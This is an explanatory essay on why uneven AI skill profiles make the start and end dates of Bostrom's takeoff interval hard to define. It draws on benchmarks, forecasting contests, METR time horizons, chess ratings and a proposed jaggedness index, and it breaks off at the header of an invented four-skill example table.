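# Uneven AI skills and the problem of dating AI takeoff

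## What the takeoff interval is and what it assumes

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from about human ability to far beyond it. The takeoff interval is the time from the date AI becomes human-level, meaning as good as a typical adult, to the date it becomes superintelligent, meaning it greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. Some forecasters expect the interval to last weeks or months, while others expect more than a decade.

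The usual definition of the takeoff interval comes from the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He separates the question of how long people will take to build a machine with human-level general intelligence from the question of how long after that a machine will become radically superintelligent. Someone can expect human-level AI to take a century and still think that superintelligence would follow within days. The book reports surveys that asked AI experts both questions. The combined sample gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. The experts gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of that, and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. Bostrom thought a quick arrival was more likely than they did.

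### One rising curve

Bostrom explains the interval with a diagram that plots the intellectual capability of the world's most advanced AI system against time. A single curve rises from well below a horizontal line, the human baseline, which marks what a representative adult can do with the information sources and technical aids available in developed countries. Takeoff begins when the curve reaches that line.

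He fixes the baseline at 2014, even if people become more capable afterwards. Some choice of this kind is hard to avoid, because AI is one of the tools people use, and a baseline that rose with those tools would rise with AI.

The next level up is the civilization baseline, the combined intellectual capability of all humanity as of 2014. Strong superintelligence is a level vastly greater than that. Takeoff ends when the curve reaches it, though the system may go on improving. This end point is stricter than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence earlier in the book, which only compares the machine with human performance, domain by domain. A machine could greatly outdo any individual at nearly everything and still fall short of billions of people working together, so the two end points can give different takeoff lengths for the same curve. Later writers tend to leave out the civilization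 baseline. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, gives Bostrom's definition of takeoff as the clock time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI.

On the way up, the system may also pass what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point at which it begins to do more of the work of improving itself than programmers, engineers and the wider research world combined. The crossover has no fixed height on the diagram, because it depends on how good the system is at improving AI and how much effort everyone else is putting in.

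The crossover matters to him because of a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort comes from the system itself, the project that runs it and the rest of the world, and the crossover is the point at which the system contributes more than the other two combined. After that, a gain in the system's capability also greatly increases the effort that goes into the next gain.

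Bostrom works through two cases. In the first, recalcitrance is constant and the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence *I*. Then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, where *k* is constant, and intelligence grows exponentially. In the second, outsiders supply a constant effort *c*, and the system gets easier to improve as it grows, with a recalcitrance of 1/*I*. While outsiders do all the work, d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, and he sets *c* so that capability doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical rate for hardware and software together. At the crossover, the system's effort equals *c*, and the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. The next doubling takes 7.5 months. Just under 18 months after the crossover, the system is a thousand times as capable, and at 18 months the formula goes to infinity. Physical limits would stop the growth before then, and Bostrom presents both cases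 only as illustrations.

*Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, applies the idea to Google. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, its staff, who spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day searching (about 0.5% of their working hours), save 0.05% of their time. The next improvement then comes 1.0005 times as fast, which nobody would notice. If Google also ran its employees' meals, driving and note-taking, and made all of it 10% better at once, they might become nearly 10% more productive, and the feedback would start to matter. The post calls this hard to imagine even for Google, and does not accept Bostrom's argument that takeoff would probably be quick. Both sides draw a single curve and disagree about how steep it is.

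### Why people care how long it is

The length of the interval determines how much time people have to react. Bostrom sorted takeoffs into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes, hours or days), and he thought a slow one the least likely. Over decades, governments could negotiate treaties, new experts could train, and people could try another approach if the first failed. Over months or years, they could apply existing institutions and security systems to the problem but would have little time to build new ones. Over hours, the outcome would depend on preparations already made.

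He also used the length of takeoff to judge whether one project could get far enough ahead of the others to dominate. In past races for strategically important technologies, the follower was typically a few months to a few years behind the leader. If takeoff lasts days, the leader will almost certainly finish before any other project starts its own. If it lasts decades, several projects may go through it at the same time, and none of them will necessarily get far enough ahead.

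More recent writers use the interval in much the same way. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid change would leave no time for extended deliberation and slow trial and error. Sarma and colleagues treat takeoff speed as one of three questions that forecasts of advanced AI depend on, and they also ask whether anyone will be able to observe the improvement in time to respond. On one view they describe, AI that does AI research could make years of progress in months or weeks. On another, superintelligence could come a decade or more after AI fully automates research and development, because hardware, data or missing theoretical insights would slow progress.

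Some people would rather set the takeoff interval's length than predict it. In their summary of an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox describe his team's proposal to replace a race to superintelligence with roughly a decade of slower, more open development, partly to allow more time for safety research.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a deliberate pause between when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board) is ready to deploy and when its owners release it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after researchers have the finished system, stay fairly fast for about another year, and then slow down. In his models, the best pause is therefore months or a few years under a wide range of assumptions. The pause begins when AGI arrives, yet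 he declines to define AGI or superintelligence precisely, and he grants that there may be no single moment of launch. He argues that the trade-off between waiting and risk does not depend on exactly where the threshold for AGI lies. That seems fair, but it is less help to a regulator or company that has to decide when the pause begins.

### What the definition needs

Measuring the length of takeoff on Bostrom's diagram requires a single quantity to plot, a date when it reaches the human baseline, and a later date when it reaches superintelligence. The takeoff interval is the time between the two dates.

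Bostrom knew that the single quantity was a simplification. He says that the diagram sets aside some complications for now, and that his equation is only qualitative until somebody specifies how to measure intelligence, design effort and recalcitrance. The equation also uses *I* both for the system's position relative to people and, once the system works on itself, for the amount of AI research it can do.

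In one passage he weighs a machine's abilities against one another to arrive at a single level. He imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at a computer's speed. It thinks much faster than an adult and remembers far more, but it knows much less, and he suggests that its overall problem-solving ability might be roughly human-equivalent. Within a few weeks it has read the Library of Congress and is at least weakly superintelligent. The example gives a start date and an end date, and the start date depends entirely on his judgment that the machine's strengths and weaknesses average out to about human level.

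Elsewhere in the book he is much more doubtful about single numbers. He writes that even if somebody could establish that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would know almost nothing about what it could do. It might be a bundle of special-purpose programs for solving intelligence tests, without even the general intelligence of a normal adult. So when he turns to what a superintelligence could achieve, he drops the single curve he uses for the timing of takeoff and lists six kinds of task: improving intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economically productive work. He thinks a system could conceivably excel at some of these and lack others, but he leaves open whether it could stay that way for long.

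The start date is no more settled than the quantity. The surveys in the book defined human-level machine intelligence as AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A machine could meet that definition while failing at a sizable minority of professions, and it might not reach the diagram's human baseline at the same time. Some AI researchers in interviews Bostrom cites thought the notion of a human level was ill-defined or misleading.

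Current takeoff models use still other start and end points. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI development, takeoff begins with an "Automated Coder", an AI model that automates the engineering work of machine learning, and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. This takes 18 months if a laboratory goes at full speed, devoting half its computing power to making AI more capable and 5% to safety. That figure and an estimate of Bostrom's interval could differ by years and both be right, because they measure different periods.

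### Many skills, many dates

A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it cannot read a shopping list. People can sensibly ask when machines overtook them at arithmetic, but hardly anyone would ask when calculators became human-level.

A system's skill profile is the list of its levels in each skill, measured against people. A calculator is far above human level at arithmetic and has no other skills. The typical adult's profile is perfectly even by definition, because the typical adult is the standard for every skill. Real people are good at some things and poor at others, but within limits. An AI system is jagged when its skill profile is much more uneven than a person's, with some skills far above human level and others below it.

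The crossing date is the date on which AI first reaches a given level in one skill. A skill can have several crossing dates, such as when AI matches a typical adult and when it far surpasses people. In chess, both dates have passed. Bostrom does not count the chess program Deep Fritz as a superintelligence because it is smart only within chess. When a machine vastly outperforms the best human minds in one field, he names the field, as in "engineering superintelligence".

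He expected early AI systems to be uneven. Computers in 2014 were good at calculating, remembering facts and following instructions to the letter, but they could not take social context into account, so he thought a young AI's strengths and weaknesses might look a little like those of a stereotypical nerd. He did not expect the unevenness to last, since a system skilled enough at improving AI could acquire the abilities it lacked.

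Unevenness now appears in the technical definitions too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the step from AGI to artificial superintelligence, acknowledges that real systems may have jagged capability profiles relative to human-level intelligence, and that progress may be just as uneven. Researchers had already used the word "jagged" for AI at work in a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, which Sarma and colleagues describe. GPT-4 helped with tasks inside its range but made results substantially worse on tasks outside it, and the researchers called the boundary a "jagged technological frontier".

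If every AI skill improved at the same pace, Bostrom's diagram would need no change, because one curve with one set of crossing dates could represent them all. If skills improve at different paces, each has its own curve, which reaches the human baseline on one date and passes far beyond it on another. AI may then be well past people in some skills before it matches them in the rest. The takeoff interval runs from one start date to one end date, so it is unclear how to define it when there are many curves.

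## Which skills AI has mastered and which still lag

In late 2026, AI is unbeatable at some games but does some work worse than a competent employee. Each skill has its own test and its own human comparison group, which may be members of the public, contest entrants or professionals. The date when AI overtakes humans at a skill can shift by a year or more depending on which group is chosen.

The profile takes the best system at each skill because a crossing date depends on the first AI to reach a level. No one system has all of these strengths. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) distinguishes between systems when it discusses GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, responded to the release by announcing that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI published the solution to a famous mathematical problem within days. But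 a different, stronger model inside OpenAI had found that solution, so it was not direct evidence about Astra.

### Moravec's paradox and the jagged frontier

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of uneven AI to 1988, long before the word "jagged" was used for it. That year, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that AI could outdo people at some demanding tasks and struggle with others that looked basic. High-level reasoning took relatively little computation, while low-level perception took a lot. Writers now call this Moravec's paradox.

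Language models did not fit this pattern. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, which people expect computers to do well. A 2023 experiment with management consultants gave the "jagged frontier" its name. As Morris and colleagues summarize it, the line between what AI could and could not do had little to do with how hard people thought a task was. Under Moravec's paradox, reasoning was expected to come before seeing and moving. The jagged frontier gives no such order, and the term serves as a warning that people are bad at guessing which tasks AI can do.

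In April 2025, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who co-wrote the 2023 study, suggested that the best models of the time were a "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that people often needed expertise to know where to trust them.

### Recall, board games and mathematics

Computers could store and reproduce text exactly long before anyone considered them intelligent, so there is no interesting date when AI passed humans at recall. The ability to read for a purpose is newer. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, when asked to start a business, read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sales reps. AI agents are also typically several times faster than skilled professionals on the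 software tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the AI evaluation organization METR keeps up to date. They often write code in one go and need to look up fewer things.

Board games have the clearest dates for when AI mastered a skill. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, in 2016. Programs beat casual players well before they beat champions. Deep Blue and AlphaGo could each play only one game.

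In mathematics, AI went from the level of a good student to surpassing experts within about two years. Morris and colleagues give scores for the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a fifteen-question contest for strong high-school students. The human average was 6.24, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 and Gemini 3 Pro 14.25. Since the entrants are far better at mathematics than a typical adult, AI must have passed typical adults by 2025.

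By September 2026, contest problems were no longer much of a test for AI. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of Epoch AI's set of research-level problems. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, calls the test saturated.

The same month, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Its computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The internal model found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check.

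Proofs are unusually well suited to AI because someone has already stated the problem and a computer can check the answer. Success at them is weaker evidence that AI can choose good problems.

### Forecasting and unfamiliar games

In forecasting, AI was far behind the best people in 2025 but about level with them on some comparisons by mid-2026. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams are equally accurate, and a negative score means the bots are worse. The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, then −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 in the next three quarters. The professionals had won every such comparison by the time *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, came out.

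Other comparisons from 2026 look better for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) finds that AI probably matches superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the institute's own benchmark.

It is harder to say when AI passed ordinary forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* follows simple bots through the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. In summer 2025, a bot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th out of 551, ahead of more than 90% of the field. But many entrants answer only a few questions. Among the 51 who answered more than three quarters of them, the bot also came 37th, behind most of the group. Whether it beat the typical competitor therefore depends on who counts as a competitor. People who enter forecasting contests for fun are also not typical adults.

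The strongest specialized systems did better. Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI from the company Preseen had just come third in the Cup, behind two people. Luck plays a large part in any forecasting contest, so the post treats people and AI as about even.

The change was even faster in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games with no instructions. Players have to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The games need no special knowledge, and people can solve all of them. The nonprofit ARC Prize announced the test on March 25, 2026. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of four leading models at launch, with 0.37%. Five weeks later, the best score in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* was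 still only 0.43%.

ARC Prize's *Results* page lists scores of 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on July 9, 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on July 24, and 99.95% for GPT-6 on September 2. By November 17, GPT-6.2 had a perfect score.

The September result depends heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard test software, which is the same for every company and has the model decide which notes to carry forward through a game. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage under the standard conditions, and it now publishes both kinds of score.

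ARC Prize had a proper human baseline, which is rare. It tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for puzzle-solving ability, and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. Because this excludes players who gave up, the bar is a little higher than the typical participant's performance. With OpenAI's tools, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI to go on needing many more attempts than people even after it could finish the games.

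September 2026 is therefore a fair date for when AI mastered this skill, if a model may use its maker's memory tools. The date applies only to small games with fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Other models still lagged that autumn. In November, the small Inkling 2 model from Thinking Machines scored 96.5% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, where several other models released that autumn also scored below 10%.

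### Long projects

Most of the evidence on long tasks comes from METR's time horizons. METR pays people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to an AI's results to find its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time. The 80% time horizon, the length at which it would succeed four times out of five, is much shorter. Task length is measured by how long people take, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in one hour.

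The people in this comparison are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They start each task with no prior knowledge of the project, as a new hire or freelancer would. METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do what someone who knows the project does in a day.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours at the start of 2026. Opus 4.6 was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long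 enough to challenge it. The first estimates of its horizons, in February, were 14.5 hours at 50% success and about one hour at 80%. The gap between those two estimates is a better guide to what relying on such a model is like than either number alone.

In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

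These time horizons are less certain as levels of skill than as a measure of growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human task times, and the growth rate barely changed. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

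Tenfold increases in the length of tasks AI can complete may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time humans need for them rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

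AI skill is uneven even within METR's own tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and succeeded only some of the time on the rest.

AI does worse on ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, for horizons at 80% success, estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for research work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation, and some from comparing tidy tasks with messy ones. METR itself found that agents did worse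 on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

Still, AI can now work for days when given a clear enough goal. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* that an Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked for a prototype operating system. The model organized more than 1,000 sub-agents over eight days, and the resulting system starts up on a laptop with working drivers, file storage, windows and a login screen.

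### Taste, judgment and dexterity

Mollick defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. In November 2026, he judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. He asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, for which he could find no public instructions, and it wrote six playable games on the first try. It also wrote a business plan that he would have found impressive from a team of his MBA students after a semester of work.

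Mollick asked Fable to recreate, in a fun way, a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version, a fifteen-week course website with tests, was accurate but, in his word, "joyless". When he asked for something beautiful, he got a children's game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, the model wrote confident readings that didn't take into account what Auden had said about the poem. Fable could fix each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it found none of them itself. Mollick is not sure whether this was a weakness in the AI, a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted.

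凤凰网 gives another of Mollick's examples. He had Fable and a group of agents build 3D worlds, and they made 328 in the first two days. He then told them to stop building new worlds and polish the old ones. Some days later, he found that the agents had created an internal bureaucracy for the polishing, with an 87,000-word rulebook. They followed the instruction diligently but failed to judge when they had done enough.

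These are one user's experiments with one model, but METR's November update reports similar results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

Most of the evidence that AI lags in taste and judgment shows only that it lags behind experts. Few typical adults could design an AI evaluation that METR would use, or write a business plan that would impress a professor of entrepreneurship. The tests don't show whether AI has already passed the typical adult in these skills.

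Moravec's paradox should apply most strongly to dexterity, but the tests that made news in 2026 don't measure it. FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and METR's tasks all run on a computer, and Mollick's definition of AGI excludes the physical world. AGI Society's list of proposed tests for general intelligence includes physical ones, such as the Coffee Test, attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The list also mentions that Waymo publishes comparisons of its driverless cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. But driving is one physical skill performed by a purpose-built machine, so it can't be used to date when robots match human dexterity.

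The table puts the skills side by side. A blank cell means that the evidence does not settle a date.

| Skill | When AI passed typical people | When AI passed experts | Where it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and reading speed | | | Far faster than any person |
| Board games | | 1997 (chess), 2016 (Go) | Far beyond the best players |
| Mathematics | By 2025 | 2026, on well-defined problems | Near-perfect on research-level test problems, and has solved a Millennium Prize problem |
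| Forecasting | By summer 2025, if "typical" means most Metaculus Cup entrants | | About level with the best people on some comparisons |
| Unfamiliar interactive games | September 2026 | | 97% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 for the leading models, under 10% for many others |
| Long software projects | | | 50% horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026, with later models near or past the limit of METR's older tasks |
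| Taste and judgment | | | Behind experts |
| Physical dexterity | | | |

### Putting a number on unevenness

Someone could look down the last column and say that AI is very jagged, or say that it is less jagged than it was. Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure it. Their method starts with a list of skills and a human comparison group for each one. It converts the AI's score on each skill into a number of standard deviations above or below the human average, a standard deviation being a measure of how much people differ from one another. For skill *i*, the raw score is

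*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *x* is the AI's result, *μ* is the human average and *σ* is the human standard deviation. A *z* of 0 is average, and a *z* of 2 beats about 98% of people if human scores follow a bell curve.

Morris and colleagues clip each score *z* at a limit *C* so that extremely high AI scores don't outweigh all the others. If *C* is 3, for example, anything above 3 becomes 3 and anything below −3 becomes −3. They acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a meaningful threshold, such as the best 1% or 0.1% of people. The clipped scores make up the jaggedness profile.

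The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of those clipped scores:

*J* = √( (1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² )

where *N* is the number of skills and *z̄* is the average of the clipped scores. *J* is 0 when the AI is equally far above or below people in everything, so an AI that is uniformly terrible is perfectly smooth. *J* carries no information about whether AI has reached human level, only about how much its skills differ.

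Morris and colleagues work through an example that uses the AIME to test mathematics and ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles, to test visual reasoning. People average 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

| Model | Mathematics (*z*) | Visual reasoning (*z*) | Average | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

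Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked in around the top 3% of human contestants in mathematics and around the bottom 16% of people in visual reasoning. With only two skills, *J* is half the distance between their scores, or (1.99 + 1.02)/2 = 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved a little in mathematics and a lot in visual reasoning, so its skills became more even and *J* fell to 0.91.

Morris and colleagues describe this as an illustration of their method, so it should not be read as a measurement of AI's unevenness. Two tests cannot represent all of human ability. The human averages also come from different groups, with strong contest students for mathematics and a much more ordinary group for the puzzles. Against typical adults, Gemini's mathematics score would be higher and its abilities would look more jagged.

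The tests also have a maximum score. Any model with perfect scores on both would have *z* scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and a *J* of 0.47, no matter how much better it was at mathematics than at puzzles. Leading models already score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so this ceiling is close.

Clipping has a similar effect. Suppose an AI is 10 standard deviations above people in one skill and average in another. Without clipping, *J* would be 5. With a limit of 3, it is 1.5, and it stays at 1.5 if the strong skill rises from 10 to 100. Clipping is sensible in a label meant to warn users about a model's possible weaknesses. But it is a serious loss for studying takeoff, because the end of takeoff depends on the difference between somewhat and vastly superhuman skills.

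The answer also depends on which skills go on the list. Morris and colleagues discuss three kinds of list: ten to twenty broad cognitive abilities taken from psychology, practical skills such as coding and writing, and the tasks people actually use AI for. Broad categories can hide gaps within them, as METR's results for GPT-5 do. Lists of practical skills can have thousands of entries, and the European Union's has about 14,000.

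### Is the profile evening out?

There is good evidence that AI's weak points are improving fast. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to almost 100% in less than six months. By some comparisons, the gap in forecasting closed within about a year. Leading models now answer nearly all the questions correctly on Humanity's First Exam, a November 2026 test of things people find easy, though they are less reliable across repeated tries. Mollick says the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations.

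But AI's skills become more even only if the weakest improve faster than the strongest, and the strongest have improved too. While AI was learning to play small puzzle games as well as the public, it went from winning mathematics contests to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve. There is no common scale for judging which improvement was larger.

Some of the unevenness may last. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's summary. Morris and colleagues suspect that this kind of training may make models' skills more uneven, and that more varied data earlier in training may even them out. METR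 expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so AI might manage minutes of one kind of work and weeks of another.

Forecasting doesn't fit this explanation well. Good forecasting depends largely on judgment, and the answers can take months to arrive, yet AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. Forecasts do eventually get a clear answer, though, while whether a website is joyless does not. So the skills that keep lagging may be those where there is no agreed answer, which is a smaller group than those that are slow to check.

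Benchmarks can make AI's skills look either more or less uneven than they are. When AI masters a benchmark, researchers build a harder one around what it still cannot do, and ARC Prize says its benchmarks must advance as AI does. This makes AI look more uneven than it would on a fixed list of skills. Tests with a maximum score make it look less uneven, because they stop measuring progress in its strongest skills. Finding out whether AI's skills are becoming more even would require testing several generations of models on the same list of skills, with tests hard enough that no model gets full marks. Morris and colleagues leave the measurement of particular models to future research.

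## Why uneven skills leave the interval without fixed dates

Katja Grace raised this difficulty in 2014, when AI had far fewer skills to compare. In *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), the first post for an online group reading Bostrom's book, she wrote that if "human-level" AI means a machine at least as good as a person at every mental skill, then in practice the first such machine will be much better than a person at many of them. It may therefore seem less "human-level" than "very super-human". The passage now also appears in *Human-Level AI* (2014) on AI Impacts, a site that publishes much of Grace's research. In *From AGI to ASI*, first published in June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks.

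By this standard, a machine becomes human-level when its last skill catches up with people. Its other skills caught up earlier, and if they kept improving, they are well ahead of people by then. The longer the last skill takes, the bigger their lead. There would be no such lead if all the skills reached human level at about the same time, or if machines stopped improving once they matched people. But AI's skills have not reached human level together, and chess programs kept improving long after they overtook the best players.

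Grace also warned forecasters that the predicted effects of human-level AI may arrive before any machine meets the definition. A system that outdid people at everything except judging poetry would not qualify, but it could already have changed the economy as much as people expected human-level AI to. She considered a looser standard, that a machine need only be competitive with a person overall, but thought it too hard to define because a microscope might pass.

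### The interval for a single skill

The takeoff interval makes sense for a single skill, as chess shows. *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in the online AI reference work Arbital, sets out a scale for comparing a machine with people in one domain and gives dates for computer chess.

| Level | Meaning | Computer chess |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing that people can't | 1966, against a master |
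| Infrahuman | Weaker, but makes some surprising moves | 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | Wins some and loses some | 1991, a home computer against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally competent people | Just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer helps it | Around 2016 |

The scale goes on to "strongly superhuman", for machines that are better by orders of magnitude or win in ways that shock experts, and "optimal", for perfect play. Computers reached perfect play in checkers in 2007. Arbital's editors marked the 2016 chess date as needing a citation.

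From par-human to superhuman took 15 years on this scale. But the 1991 opponent was a strong amateur, and a typical adult is closer to a beginner. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) therefore starts much earlier. It uses Elo ratings, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts their results. If one player is *d* points ahead, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

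*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A beginner at chess has a rating of about 800, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The first complete chess program, from 1957, probably played at about 800. In 2006, a program called Rybka reached 2902. Computers took about 49 years to go from beginner to better than the best human player.

Both ends of the chess interval can be disputed. The rating for 1957 comes from a graph by Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find his sources. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, gives about forty years, because he stops at Deep Blue's win in 1997. AI Impacts uses a later end date, since winning one match does not prove that a machine is the stronger player overall. Rybka's 20-point lead was also small, giving an expected score of only 53%. The best program in July 2020 had a rating of 3558, which implies a score of about 98% against Carlsen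 at his peak, though the comparison is rough because programs and people mostly play in separate pools. If "greatly exceeds" requires that sort of margin, the chess takeoff ended closer to 2020. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a chess program an expected win rate of 98.8% against the strongest human player ever.

These disagreements are easy to settle by choosing one rating for human level and another for superhuman, then finding the date of each in the record. This works because chess combines a player's skills into a single rating. A player may be brilliant in openings and poor in endgames, but every game has one result, and the rating depends only on results.

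Other skills lack such a simple measure. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison on AI research tasks from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. With a two-hour limit, the top AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With 32 hours, the humans outscored the agents two to one, so whether AI had passed people at "AI research" depended on the time limit.

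Intervals also differ greatly in length. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that Go programs were better than beginners by 1987 but did not surpass the best player until 2017. Computers were therefore superhuman at chess but not at Go for 11 years. Recent progress on some academic tests has been much quicker. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, experts scored 65% and the best model 39%, and models passed the experts within about a year. That is a much smaller improvement than going from beginner to champion, so the time it took isn't directly comparable to the 49 years for chess. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to the 2026 AI Index figures that Margondai and colleagues cite.

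### An invented example with four skills

Records of real skills are messy, and the skills aren't measured on a common scale, so invented numbers make the rest of the argument easier to follow. Later sections use the same numbers.

A hypothetical AI system has four skills: recall, mathematics, long projects and manual dexterity. In each skill, level 0 matches human ability and level 3 is the superhuman line, where the system greatly exceeds people. The system's level in each skill rises steadily, and *t* is the number of years since recall reached level 0.

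| Skill | Level in year *t* | Reaches 0 (human level) | Reaches 3 (superhuman) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
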